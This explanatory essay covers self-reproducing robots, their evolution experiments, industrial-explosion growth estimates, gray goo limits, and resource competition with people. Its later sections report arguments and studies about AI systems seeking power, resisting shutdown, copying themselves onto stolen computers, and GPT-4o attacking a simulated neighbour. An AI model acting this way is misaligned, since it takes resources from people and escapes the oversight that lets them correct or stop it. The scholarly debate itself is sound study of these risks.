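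Programs that drove robots towards the sun spread anyway, because robots that gather in one place meet more robots. In a run with 19 e-pucks, this behaviour appeared early but disappeared after 400 seconds, and the number of active robots dropped to eight. The behaviour then returned, and eventually all 19 robots were active, most near the sun. At 1,400 seconds an experimenter moved the sun to the other end. The number of active robots fell to 14, then recovered to 18 as the robots slowly followed. Seven more runs with similar settings gave comparable results, though all of them had periods without any common behaviour.

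Larger populations were more likely to end up going to the sun. The team simulated the same task with 10 to 80 agents and classified a sample of runs by hand. The agents ended up going to the sun in 59 per cent of these runs and died out in 20 per cent. With 50 agents or more, all of them ended up heading for the sun in 85 per cent of runs. To compensate for having only 20 real robots, the team gave a new random program to any robot that had been inactive for five generations. They also limited each robot's list to the first 17 programs it met, so that selection would still work in a small arena.

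A habit of meeting at a landmark spread among the real e-puck robots. Energy foraging evolved only in the simulation, since the real robots had no energy to find. They ran for 30 to 45 minutes on batteries that people had charged, and their number never increased.

The sun example also shows that a program can spread without helping its robot survive. When copying takes only a moment of contact, even a program that drains its robot's battery could spread if it reached enough other robots before the battery died. The need for energy limits such programs only if robots usually run out of power before meeting many others.

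### A robot arm that builds bodies

Robots can copy programs to each other in moments, but a person or machine has to build each new body. This is one reason researchers have mostly evolved robots in simulation and only occasionally built the best of the final generation, as the article *Robot Evolution* notes.

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida built every candidate robot. Working in Zurich and Cambridge, they used a robot arm they called a "mother robot" to glue cubes together into small robots that could shuffle across a surface. Some cubes were plain wood, while the active ones were 6 centimetres wide and contained a motor that turned one face back and forth.

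Each small robot had a genome of one to five genes. Each gene specified which kind of cube to add, how to turn it, where to glue it and how its motor should move. The arm built the robot by following the genes in order, then put it in a test area, where an overhead camera measured how far it travelled in a few seconds. To produce the next generation, a computer kept the fastest designs unchanged and made the others by altering genes or combining genes from two parents. Faster robots were more likely to become parents.

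The team ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. The table gives the average speed of the best three robots in the first and last generations.

| Surface and conditions | First generation (cm per second) | Last generation (cm per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Carpet | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Carpet, with fixed motor settings | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Soft foam | 2.8 | 6.7 |
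| Soft foam, fixed motor settings, people steadying the robots | 5.0 | 7.2 |

In the third experiment, the motors always moved in the same way, so the doubling in speed must have come from changes in the bodies. The last experiment produced the fastest robots, but it also started with designs that had done well earlier. Speeds varied a good deal from test to test, even for the same design, so small differences mean little.

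The arm's abilities limited which bodies could evolve. It could hold no more than 550 grams, which meant three active cubes at most. It had limited reach, could add cubes only on top, and could not build anything that would fall over during assembly. In each of the first four experiments, one shape came to dominate the population. When people steadied the unfinished robots in the last experiment, more varied shapes appeared, and new successful ones were still emerging in the tenth generation.

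The computer chose the parents using a measure of speed that the researchers had set. People also supplied the parts. In a later study with the same kind of arm, *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots*, every active cube had its own battery, controller, radio and motor. After each test in the 2015 experiments, people took the robots apart and scraped off the glue so that the arm could reuse the cubes.

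"Mother" is a misleading name because the arm does not make arms. In von Neumann's terms, it is a constructor that follows descriptions of other machines, and no description of the arm itself exists. The robots it builds cannot build anything. Evolution can therefore improve the small robots, but it cannot improve the arm or remove the limits the arm imposes.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a British and Dutch collaboration that started in 2018, aimed at more complicated bodies. In its design, a 3D printer makes a plastic skeleton and a robot arm attaches ready-made "organs", such as wheels, sensors and a controller. Each new robot learns to control its body before it is tested. Software then combines the designs of successful parents, which may be real or simulated robots. Printing the skeleton makes production somewhat more self-sufficient than gluing finished cubes together, but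 people still supply the organs and set the test used to select parents.

### What an ecosystem would need

A lasting population of machines would need to take in energy, reproduce, pass on variations and reuse the material of machines that have stopped working. The experiments on competition and inheritance have little to offer on reuse, yet without it a population with a fixed stock of parts must come to an end. A stock of 1,000 modules is enough for 200 robots of five modules each. If a fraction f of the modules from every dead robot goes into new ones, the total number of robots that can ever exist rises to

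200 / (1 − f)

With f at 0.9, that is 2,000. The population still dies out eventually, unless the machines can make new modules.

In *Robot Metabolism*, robots replaced a failing link with a fresh one, but the old link rolled away. According to *Robots eating other robots*, Wyder, who led that work, does not want a system in which robots hunt and feed on one another.

None of the machines in the table meets all four requirements, though physical robots have met some of them separately, usually with a lot of help. The Cyber Rodents come closest to combining energy intake with inherited variation. Their bodies could do both, but the long evolutionary runs took place in simulation.

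| Requirement | What physical robots have done | What people supplied or did |
|---|---|---|
| Energy intake | Brussels robots shared a charger and freed energy for it; Cyber Rodents recharged from battery packs | The electricity, the charger and the battery packs |
| Reproduction of bodies | The "seal" and "trilobite" of *Robotic Budding* each assembled one copy | Charged modules and steering |
| Reproduction of programs | E-pucks copied control programs to one another | The robots, their charged batteries and the tracking system |
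| Inherited variation in programs | Altered programs spread among e-pucks without a score | New random programs for robots that stayed inactive |
| Inherited variation in bodies | A robot arm built ten generations of altered designs | The cubes and the measure of speed that decided the parents |
| Recycling of the dead | None without people; Robot Metabolism only swapped in a spare link | In the robot-arm experiments, people took old robots apart for reuse |

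## How fast could a population of machines grow?

If robots could build more robots without help, every new robot would add to the workforce, so the population would grow faster the larger it became. Starting from N₀ robots, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time. The table follows 1,000 robots with three different doubling times.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 5 years | Time to reach a billion |
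|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.1 million | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 20 months |
| One year | 2,000 | 32,000 | 20 years |
| Five years | 1,150 | 2,000 | 100 years |

Growth at the rate in the top row could not last, because at 70 kilograms each, the robots would outweigh the Moon within five years. The starting number matters much less than the doubling time, since beginning with 10,000 robots instead of 1,000 saves only three or four doublings.

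Software can spread faster than any of this, because copying a program doesn't require building a new body.

### A fixed supply of parts

The formula holds only while each robot can go on building at the same pace. Suppose the robots make everything except one part, and people deliver enough of that part for S robots a year. At first the deliveries are more than the robots can use. Once the population needs more than S a year, it can grow only as fast as the parts arrive:

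N(t) = N₁ + S × t

Here N₁ is the number of robots when the shortage begins, and t is the time since then. Exponential growth has become linear.

Precision reducers, the compact gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint, are a realistic example. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, their supply currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. Even if a self-building population that doubled every year received all of those reducers, its exponential growth would end at about 720,000 robots. The next three doublings would take 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 years. Reaching a billion would take 2,000 years instead of about ten. If each robot lasted ten years, the population could never pass five million, because by then 500,000 would be wearing out every year.

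Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. A long-run estimate therefore has to include the factories that make reducers, the machines in those factories, and the industries that supply them.

### Robots that pay for robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages of growth once AI can do all the thinking that people do at work. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories, robots and other equipment could reproduce themselves about once a year using current physical technology. Eventually, very small machines take over production.

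A quick way to estimate a doubling time is to calculate how long a robot would take to earn the price of another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates six months for humanoids that cost about $100,000 and work almost around the clock, about five times the hours of a full-time employee. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates six weeks, because it assumes a robot that costs only $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour.

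The price could well fall that far. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that costs drop by 20 per cent with every doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000. But the article gives a range of 5 to 40 per cent for other industries, which would put the price between about $60,000 and $600.

These payback times indicate how eagerly investors would order robots, but not whether anyone could build them that quickly. The earnings would also shrink as robots competed with one another for work.

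### Counting what every industry needs

Binder's main estimate avoids this problem by starting from what industries use. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. Binder added two industries, robots and computing, to do the work people do now, and calculated how fast all the industries together could make more of themselves.

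The mathematics comes from von Neumann, who worked on growing economies as well as self-reproducing machines. Suppose a set of mines, mills and factories worth $100 billion can produce another $60 billion worth of them a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the new ones start work at once and their output also goes into expansion, the set doubles in about 14 months.

The figures in the table come from Parts 1 and 3 of Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which gives the details.

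| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Production methods of 2017, factories running as in a national emergency | 1.2 years |
| Production methods of 2017, factories running every hour of the week | 9 months |
| As in the first row, but people consume part of the output | 2.2 years |
| Existing or older methods, chosen to suit cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

Older production methods would speed up growth because they used less machinery, though more labour. A steel mill in 1947 needed less equipment per tonne than a modern one but many more workers, and with cheap robots the extra labour would hardly matter.

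Today's economy takes about 15 years to double, according to Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Binder attributes the difference mainly to reinvestment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be too few workers to staff many more factories. A drop in the doubling time from 15 years to one would be smaller than the two earlier drops Hanson describes, from about 250,000 years among foragers to about 1,000 among farmers, and then to 15 with industry.

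An economy would need time to reach these speeds, because the present one makes many consumer goods and relatively few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder calculates that after full automation, energy output would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. The number of robots would grow from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth.

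### Mines, power, buildings and chips

Declining ore quality would slow growth only slightly. As miners use up the best deposits, they have to process more rock, and Binder estimates that copper and nickel mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Because mining is only about 1 per cent of output, this would lengthen a doubling time of 10.6 months to about 10.8. These figures reflect the cost of mines better than the time it takes to open them, which is often several years.

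Energy is a tighter limit. Building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. Solar panels avoid both problems, but they must first generate the energy needed to make more panels. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that switching from today's energy sources to solar power would lengthen the doubling time from about 7 months to 17. The estimate in Part 1 included only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was not enough after a reader objected.

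Better technology could loosen the limit considerably. Binder sketches thin panels designed to last one year instead of 25, and calculates that such a power system, including the factories needed to build it, could double in ten days to a month. This calculation considers only the limit set by energy. Complicated products such as robots and chips might take longer, and Binder finds them harder to assess.

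Construction time becomes more important as everything else gets faster. In a simplified economy where factories could produce a multiple a of their own value each year, and new factories took L years to start working, the growth rate g would satisfy

g = a × e^(−g × L)

and the doubling time would be 0.69/g. With a at 1, a delay of half a year lengthens the doubling time from about 8 months to 12. If the factories became ten times as productive, the doubling time without any delay would be only 25 days, but with the same half-year delay it would still be about three months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one or two years.

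Chips are probably the weakest point in the estimate. A reader of Part 1 argued that chip-making is so complex, and its equipment so slow to order, that even huge spending might not double it every year. Binder, who had not yet studied the question in detail, replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build more chip factories in advance. The calculation also leaves out trade. In effect, it assumes American industry can make everything it uses, although the United States imports many advanced chips and the lithography machines that print them.

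Nobody knows how many chips the robots would need, either. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time is still only just over two years, but a tenfold increase covers only part of that range.

### Weak links

Many economists expect far slower growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied how automation has contributed to American growth and argue that "weak links" will hold back the effects of AI. If production needs every task on a long list, speeding up most of them achieves little while the rest stay slow. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports their estimates that output would be about 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable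 some time after 2100.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies similar reasoning to physical tasks that resist automation. If computing power is limited, people may keep doing these tasks because automating them costs too much. If it is unlimited, people will keep doing them only if at least one essential task cannot be automated with any amount of computing. That condition is hard to meet for work such as wiring a cabinet or fixing a pump, which people already do with ordinary hands and tools.

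Binder answers that having a few tasks machines can't do would mostly limit growth later, rather than slow it from the start. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every 1.2 years, that would take about five years. The argument works well for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but much less well for maintaining a lithography machine, which former shop assistants could not all learn to do in time.

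The two sides mostly disagree about whether machines will do all the work. Binder acknowledges that slow growth may be the right forecast if they don't. The input-output model assumes full automation rather than deriving it.

Robot production has not come close to these speeds. Epoch AI estimates that it doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot, in factories staffed by people. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported in 2025 that Tesla planned to make at least 50,000 Optimus robots in 2026. In July 2026 the company was still installing its first Optimus production lines, and Musk told analysts that there was "no existing supply chain" for the robot, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators of explosive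 growth, found no decisive evidence of such growth that month.

### Gray goo

Small machines can in principle reproduce faster than large ones. An arm one-fifth as long travels a fifth as far in each movement, so at the same speed it takes a fifth of the time. An engineer who commented on Part 3 estimated that a machine shop at one-fifth scale could double in about five weeks. Machines the size of bacteria might double in minutes.

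K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of manufacturing with molecular machines, warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the gray goo problem, although Drexler said the replicators need not be gray or gooey. No such replicator exists, and nobody knows how to build one.

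Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* ("ecophagy" means eating the environment), made the first detailed estimate of how fast such machines could spread. He estimated that the simplest machine able to digest all kinds of living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds at best. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes, and they need much more specific food and temperatures.

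All living things together contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of these machines. A single replicator would multiply to that mass in 109 doublings, or about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling. Wind would take around a month to spread replicators across the globe from one place, but releasing them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes.

A shortage of materials could slow population growth. Some published designs for molecular machines are about 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while living matter contains about 0.2 per cent. A replicator built that way might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or five days instead of three hours. A better design could probably use less sulphur.

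Waste heat is a more stubborn limit. Freitas estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would release about 100 million joules. The last doubling, in which the replicators consume the remaining half of the living world, would release roughly 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. If the surface warmed by 4 °C, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ extra watts, some 500 times as much power as humanity uses. The last doubling would therefore take at least

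5 × 10²³ joules / 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 20 months. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter.

| Warming | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4 °C | About 20 months |
| 19 °C | About 4 months |
| 39 °C | About 6 weeks |
| Until water boils | About 12 days |

The heat limit slows growth in much the same way as the fixed supply of reducers. Once the replicators produce as much heat as the planet can shed at a given temperature, they can add only a fixed mass per day, and every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If they kept the warming to 19 °C, they would reach this point when they made up 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

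The replicators' heat would also reveal them, so Freitas proposed that satellites watch the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. Replicators slow enough to escape notice would need many years, and plants would grow back in the meantime. To outpace that regrowth, the replicators would have to consume more than a minimum share of all living matter each year, estimated at between 0.4 and 10 per cent.

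These numbers depend heavily on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might need only a thousandth as much energy. The last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than living cells.

Freitas concluded that people could detect every scenario early, but one of the paper's examples leaves very little time to respond. "Gray dust" would float in the air and use sunlight to build copies of itself from carbon dioxide and other gases. In theory, after 1.85 days it could block 1 per cent of the sunlight, about the least that instruments of the time could detect. It could block nearly all of it 3.5 hours later. Its growth would then become linear because the dust would shade itself. Better dust monitors might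 raise the alarm much sooner if they were already installed.

In a reply to Freitas, Peter McCluskey objected that replicators could destroy living things without consuming them. Killing a tree takes far less energy than turning it into machines, so the damage might spread about ten times faster than the heat calculation suggests. McCluskey also doubted that detection was the hard part, since people can detect AIDS and wildfires but often struggle to stop them. This is a strong objection to relying on heat alone, and Freitas and Merkle later accepted that effective countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

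Drexler came to think that the debate had focused on the wrong kind of machine. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summarised its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that do not replicate themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things with molecular precision. A replicator in the wild has to find its own food, digest whatever it finds and carry all its equipment. A benchtop factory does not need these abilities if people supply it with purified chemicals and electricity. It could still make parts for a second factory, so output could grow exponentially under its owners' control, and the machines would stop if people stopped supplying them.

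Manufacturers would therefore have little reason to build gray goo, and Freitas thought it highly unlikely that anyone would create it purely by accident. Neither argument rules out someone building it as a weapon.

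## Could such machines compete with people for energy and materials?

Any machine that runs on electricity competes with people for energy in a small way. A robot vacuum cleaner adds a little to its owner's electricity bill, which the owner accepts in return for a clean floor. The worry, which is much older than the robots, is about machines that would take far more than people want to give them.

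### From Butler to a robot at a socket

In "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, as Boudry and Friederich recall in *The Selfish Machine?*. He thought the machines would treat people fairly well, but he ended the article by calling for war against the machines. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he answered the objection that machines cannot reproduce without people by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without bees. RepRap's designers later compared their printer to clover because it also needs another species to reproduce, but they welcomed that relationship.

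In *March of the Machines* (1997), the British roboticist Kevin Warwick argued that selection could lead machines to take over even if they had no intention of doing so at the start. If machines could modify themselves, those that happened to change towards a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist when people tried to switch them off. The book's forecasts have proved inaccurate, including one on its cover that robots would have the brain power of cats within five years.

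Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made self-reproduction a central concern of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 *Wired* article, because one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot companies bidding against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) brought leading researchers together in California to discuss whether people might lose control of AI. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) began its report on the meeting with Willow Garage's PR2, a robot that could open doors and find electrical outlets, and a photo caption read "Servant now, master later?" The researchers were less alarmed. They generally discounted the idea of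 a highly centralised superintelligence, and talked about lost jobs, criminals using AI and computer viruses that nobody could get rid of.

A year later, in Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness*, the game designer Will Wright described machines becoming self-aware, then replicating, then building better machines without us. The logician Selmer Bringsjord replied that properly programmed machines follow their programming and do not acquire any "supernatural power". Wright did not explain why the machines would take anything from people, and Bringsjord assumed that they would be properly programmed.

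### The argument in full

The argument that machines will take resources from people has five premises.

1. Machines need resources that people also need.
2. Their programs, or selection among them, favour taking more.
3. They can take resources without permission.
4. Their numbers can grow.
5. People cannot stop them.

The argument holds only if all five conditions are met. A robot vacuum cleaner meets only the first, so it can coexist with its owner indefinitely.

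### Electricity, land, minerals and food

Robots clearly use some of the things that people use, but the amounts matter. Suppose there were a billion robots, each drawing an average of 500 watts:

1,000,000,000 × 500 watts = 0.5 terawatts

A billion robots averaging 500 watts each would use 4,380 terawatt-hours a year, about as much electricity as the United States uses. The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 3.4 terawatts, so the robots would need about 15 per cent of it. An average of 500 watts is probably too high for the bodies alone, because Tesla's prototype used that much only when walking briskly. But a robot may also rely on computers elsewhere. If each one kept a one-kilowatt AI chip busy in a data centre, the total would be 1.5 terawatts, or 44 per cent of what the world now generates.

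The table assumes that each robot weighs 70 kilograms and contains one kilogram of neodymium magnets. It also assumes that a solar farm produces an average of 10 watts per square metre of land, including nights and cloudy weather.

| Resource | What a billion robots would need | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4,380 terawatt-hours a year | About 15% of world generation |
| Land for solar farms | 50,000 square kilometres | About 0.3% of the world's cropland |
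| All materials | 70 million tonnes, once | Less than 4% of one year's steel production |
| Neodymium magnets | 1 million tonnes, once | Roughly four years of world production |
| Food | None | |

A billion robots would run short of electricity and a few special materials long before they ran short of land or ordinary metal. People can also recycle the metal from worn-out robots, whereas robots need new electricity every day.

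Robots would compete with people for food only indirectly, through the land, water and energy that farms need. Most robots can't use food as fuel, and the few that have digested flies or fruit used tiny amounts. People already use some farmland to produce fuel, and the United States turns more than a third of its maize into ethanol. Robots would have little reason to add to the demand for ethanol, because a hectare of solar panels yields dozens of times as much energy as a hectare of maize grown for ethanol. But solar farms often occupy flat farmland, and their owners can usually pay more for it than farmers can.

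The first billion robots would put a heavy load on the grid but would not threaten human survival. A trillion could, because their solar farms would cover 50 million square kilometres, a third of the Earth's land. A population of a billion would reach a trillion in only ten doublings. The risk of serious conflict over resources therefore depends mostly on whether the machines, or the people who run them, would have a reason to stop the robot population from growing.

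### Do most goals make resources useful?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and it became known as instrumental convergence. For example, a robot that makes paperclips and a robot that cures diseases can both do more with more energy, metal and computing power. Either could take resources that people need, without disliking people, if those resources would help with its goal and it had no sufficiently strong reason to leave them alone.

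Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition combines the claim that certain things, such as resources, would be useful for many different goals with the claim that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad says that money, for example, would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue resources to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

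Several researchers have tried to prove something like this mathematically. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines the power an agent has in a given state as

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

Here V is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, R is the reward for the state itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. The average is over the many reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent has more power where it has more options.

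Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it can settle in any of three states. If the four end states have random rewards, shutting down is best only a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of agents with random rewards would avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the claim about resources is an extrapolation. Second, the theorems cover agents whose values are shuffled at random, but a real agent acts on the values it has, which its developers did not choose at random. The third objection is to the counting itself. Suppose the example also included a "Dreamland" of 96 harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. By the same counting, 96 per cent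 of random agents would go there and stay. If that is right, people could make most dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do.

These objections work well against the theorems but do less to show that machines will be restrained. Thorstad argues that modern language models understand instructions too well to pursue a goal whatever the harm, and reports that GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But in most of Masumori and Ikegami's trials, GPT-4o attacked its starving neighbour, at least until it was told that this was a game. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

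In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of convergence. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of gambles over outcomes. Tarsney then proves that, in several senses of "larger", agents with random goals are at least as likely to choose more power as less. Money, energy and computing power count as power in this sense if they help with every goal, an assumption Tarsney admits is idealised.

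Often, though, nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between ruling out one, which leaves the other nine equally likely, and making one three times as likely as each of the others.

| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent: nine outcomes are good | 100% chance of a good outcome | 92% |
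| Demanding agent: one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

The easily pleased agent should rule out the bad outcome, and the demanding one should favour the good outcome. Nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing what it wants. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of gaining near-total power, which would suit almost any goal. It is much less useful in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and other powerful agents resist.

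Other philosophers have narrowed the claim. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with random desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people may reduce an agent's options, because it leaves fewer others to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states. A state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people in them.

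There is a real but limited reason to expect machines to take more energy and materials. It is strongest for a machine with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A delivery robot with a full battery has little use for a second charger, and a robot designed to keep its energy at a set level has none. Engineers choose which kind of goal to give a machine, though it may not always end up with the goal they intended.

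### Does selection favour selfish machines?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even if some developers build altruistic AI systems, less scrupulous ones will outcompete them. The argument relies on natural selection, not on what any machine works out about its goals. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and spread more or less successfully because of those traits. AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and companies drop the rest. Hendrycks imagines one firm that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally earn more, and other firms will copy it.

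"Selfish" here describes effects, not motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later statement of the same argument, uses the word for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI acts selfishly if it helps engineers build a smarter but less understandable successor, even if they asked it to. Such a broad definition makes the argument's conclusion easier to reach but less alarming.

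There is good evidence that selection can produce selfish programs. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. *More Recent Developments* describes how some evolved, without anyone intending it, into parasites that could copy themselves only by using their neighbours' code. But Ray let the programs reproduce without choosing among them, which is not how companies develop robots.

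Boudry and Friederich build their reply on this difference, comparing AI development to domestication. Dogs have competed to breed for thousands of years, yet they are far gentler than wolves because people chose which ones bred. AI companies likewise select for the obedience and helpfulness that customers want. They also copy features from rivals and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection typically works through small changes within separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

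Luc Steels, whose Brussels robots knocked on boxes to free electricity for their charger, has since taken the more worried side of this debate. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines it. They doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding cattle, because selecting AI for intelligence may well make it better at escaping control, whereas selecting cows for milk does not make them better at escaping. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports their claim that, because AI and people use the same resources, an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert some that are vital to human survival.

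They also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If ten of 1,000 running copies of a program happen to ignore a shutdown command, the command stops only the other 990. If those ten then copy themselves until there are 1,000 again, the next command stops none of them.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. This is a poor comparison, because a chess program can do nothing except choose moves. He has a better reply to the objection from Müller and colleagues that no single breeder controls the selection of AI, because hobbyists, criminals and rival companies all copy and modify it. Boudry points out that thousands of independent farmers bred the world's crops and dogs, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely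 to produce one dominant type. Criminals may breed harmful AI, but the harm would then come from the criminals' aims.

Boudry expects that AI will eventually go feral somewhere. He predicts a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In a footnote he acknowledges an exception, that our ancestors hunted several large species to extinction, but he thinks feral AIs would differ because they would face tame AIs as well as people.

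Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that tests of a complicated system can miss rare catastrophic failures, so even careful breeders may misjudge the systems they breed. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other computers. They argue that the stakes are high enough that regulators should act before the danger is certain.

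Electricity costs give robot breeders another reason to select against excessive energy use, since whoever pays for the power will prefer a robot that does more work per watt-hour. Selection would favour robots that use more energy only if the extra energy earned more than it cost, or if the robots got it without paying. According to *More Recent Developments*, physical self-reproducers need much more research before they show any significant evolution in practice.

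### Taking without permission

Some programs already use electricity without permission. Criminals infect other people's computers with software that mines cryptocurrency, and the victims pay for the power. The criminals keep the money, but the software's spread shows that a machine can run on resources taken without consent. An AI that copied itself onto rented or stolen computers could do the same without a criminal directing it, and the experiments that Müller and colleagues cite make this fairly plausible.

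Robots would have a harder time stealing electricity. The Hopkins Beast plugged itself into ordinary wall sockets in the 1960s, but those were in its own laboratory's corridors. A humanoid would have to stand at a stranger's socket, in plain view, for more than two hours to take in enough energy for eight hours of walking. Stealing from the grid on a large scale would require cables, transformers and a place to hide them.

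Growth makes the robots even easier to notice, because it uses mines, factories and chips that people can see and mostly control. A robot population also cannot recover from a shutdown as quickly as copied software can. For the foreseeable future, people could stop a fleet that resisted control by withholding parts and electricity, provided they noticed in time and agreed to do it.

Agreeing to switch such robots off might be harder than doing it. If they ran the power stations and harvested the crops, switching them off would hurt their owners and everyone who depended on their work. People may find it easier to stop a machine that steals electricity than one whose owner pays for its power.

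### When owners do the allocating

Moravec's robot companies acquired resources by paying more than people could. In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this might happen without any machine seeking power. In his scenario, companies gradually automate their management as well as their labour. An automated mine sells metal to an automated factory, the factory sells robots back to the mine, and both reinvest what they earn. Once the loop supplies all its own needs, it no longer depends on human workers or customers, and it can keep growing while using up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

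Binder gives doubling times of 1.2 years for an automated economy that reinvests everything and 2.2 years for one whose people consume part of the output. After 12 years, the first economy would be about 1,000 times its original size and the second about 44 times. The pressure to reduce people's share could therefore be strong, because a country or company that gave its people less would outgrow one that gave them more, and could then outbid it for energy and materials.

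*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. The economy currently serves people fairly well because it depends on them. About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay workers, who spend most of that income on things they want. If machines did the work, money would no longer go to people by default, and fewer businesses would have a reason to serve them.

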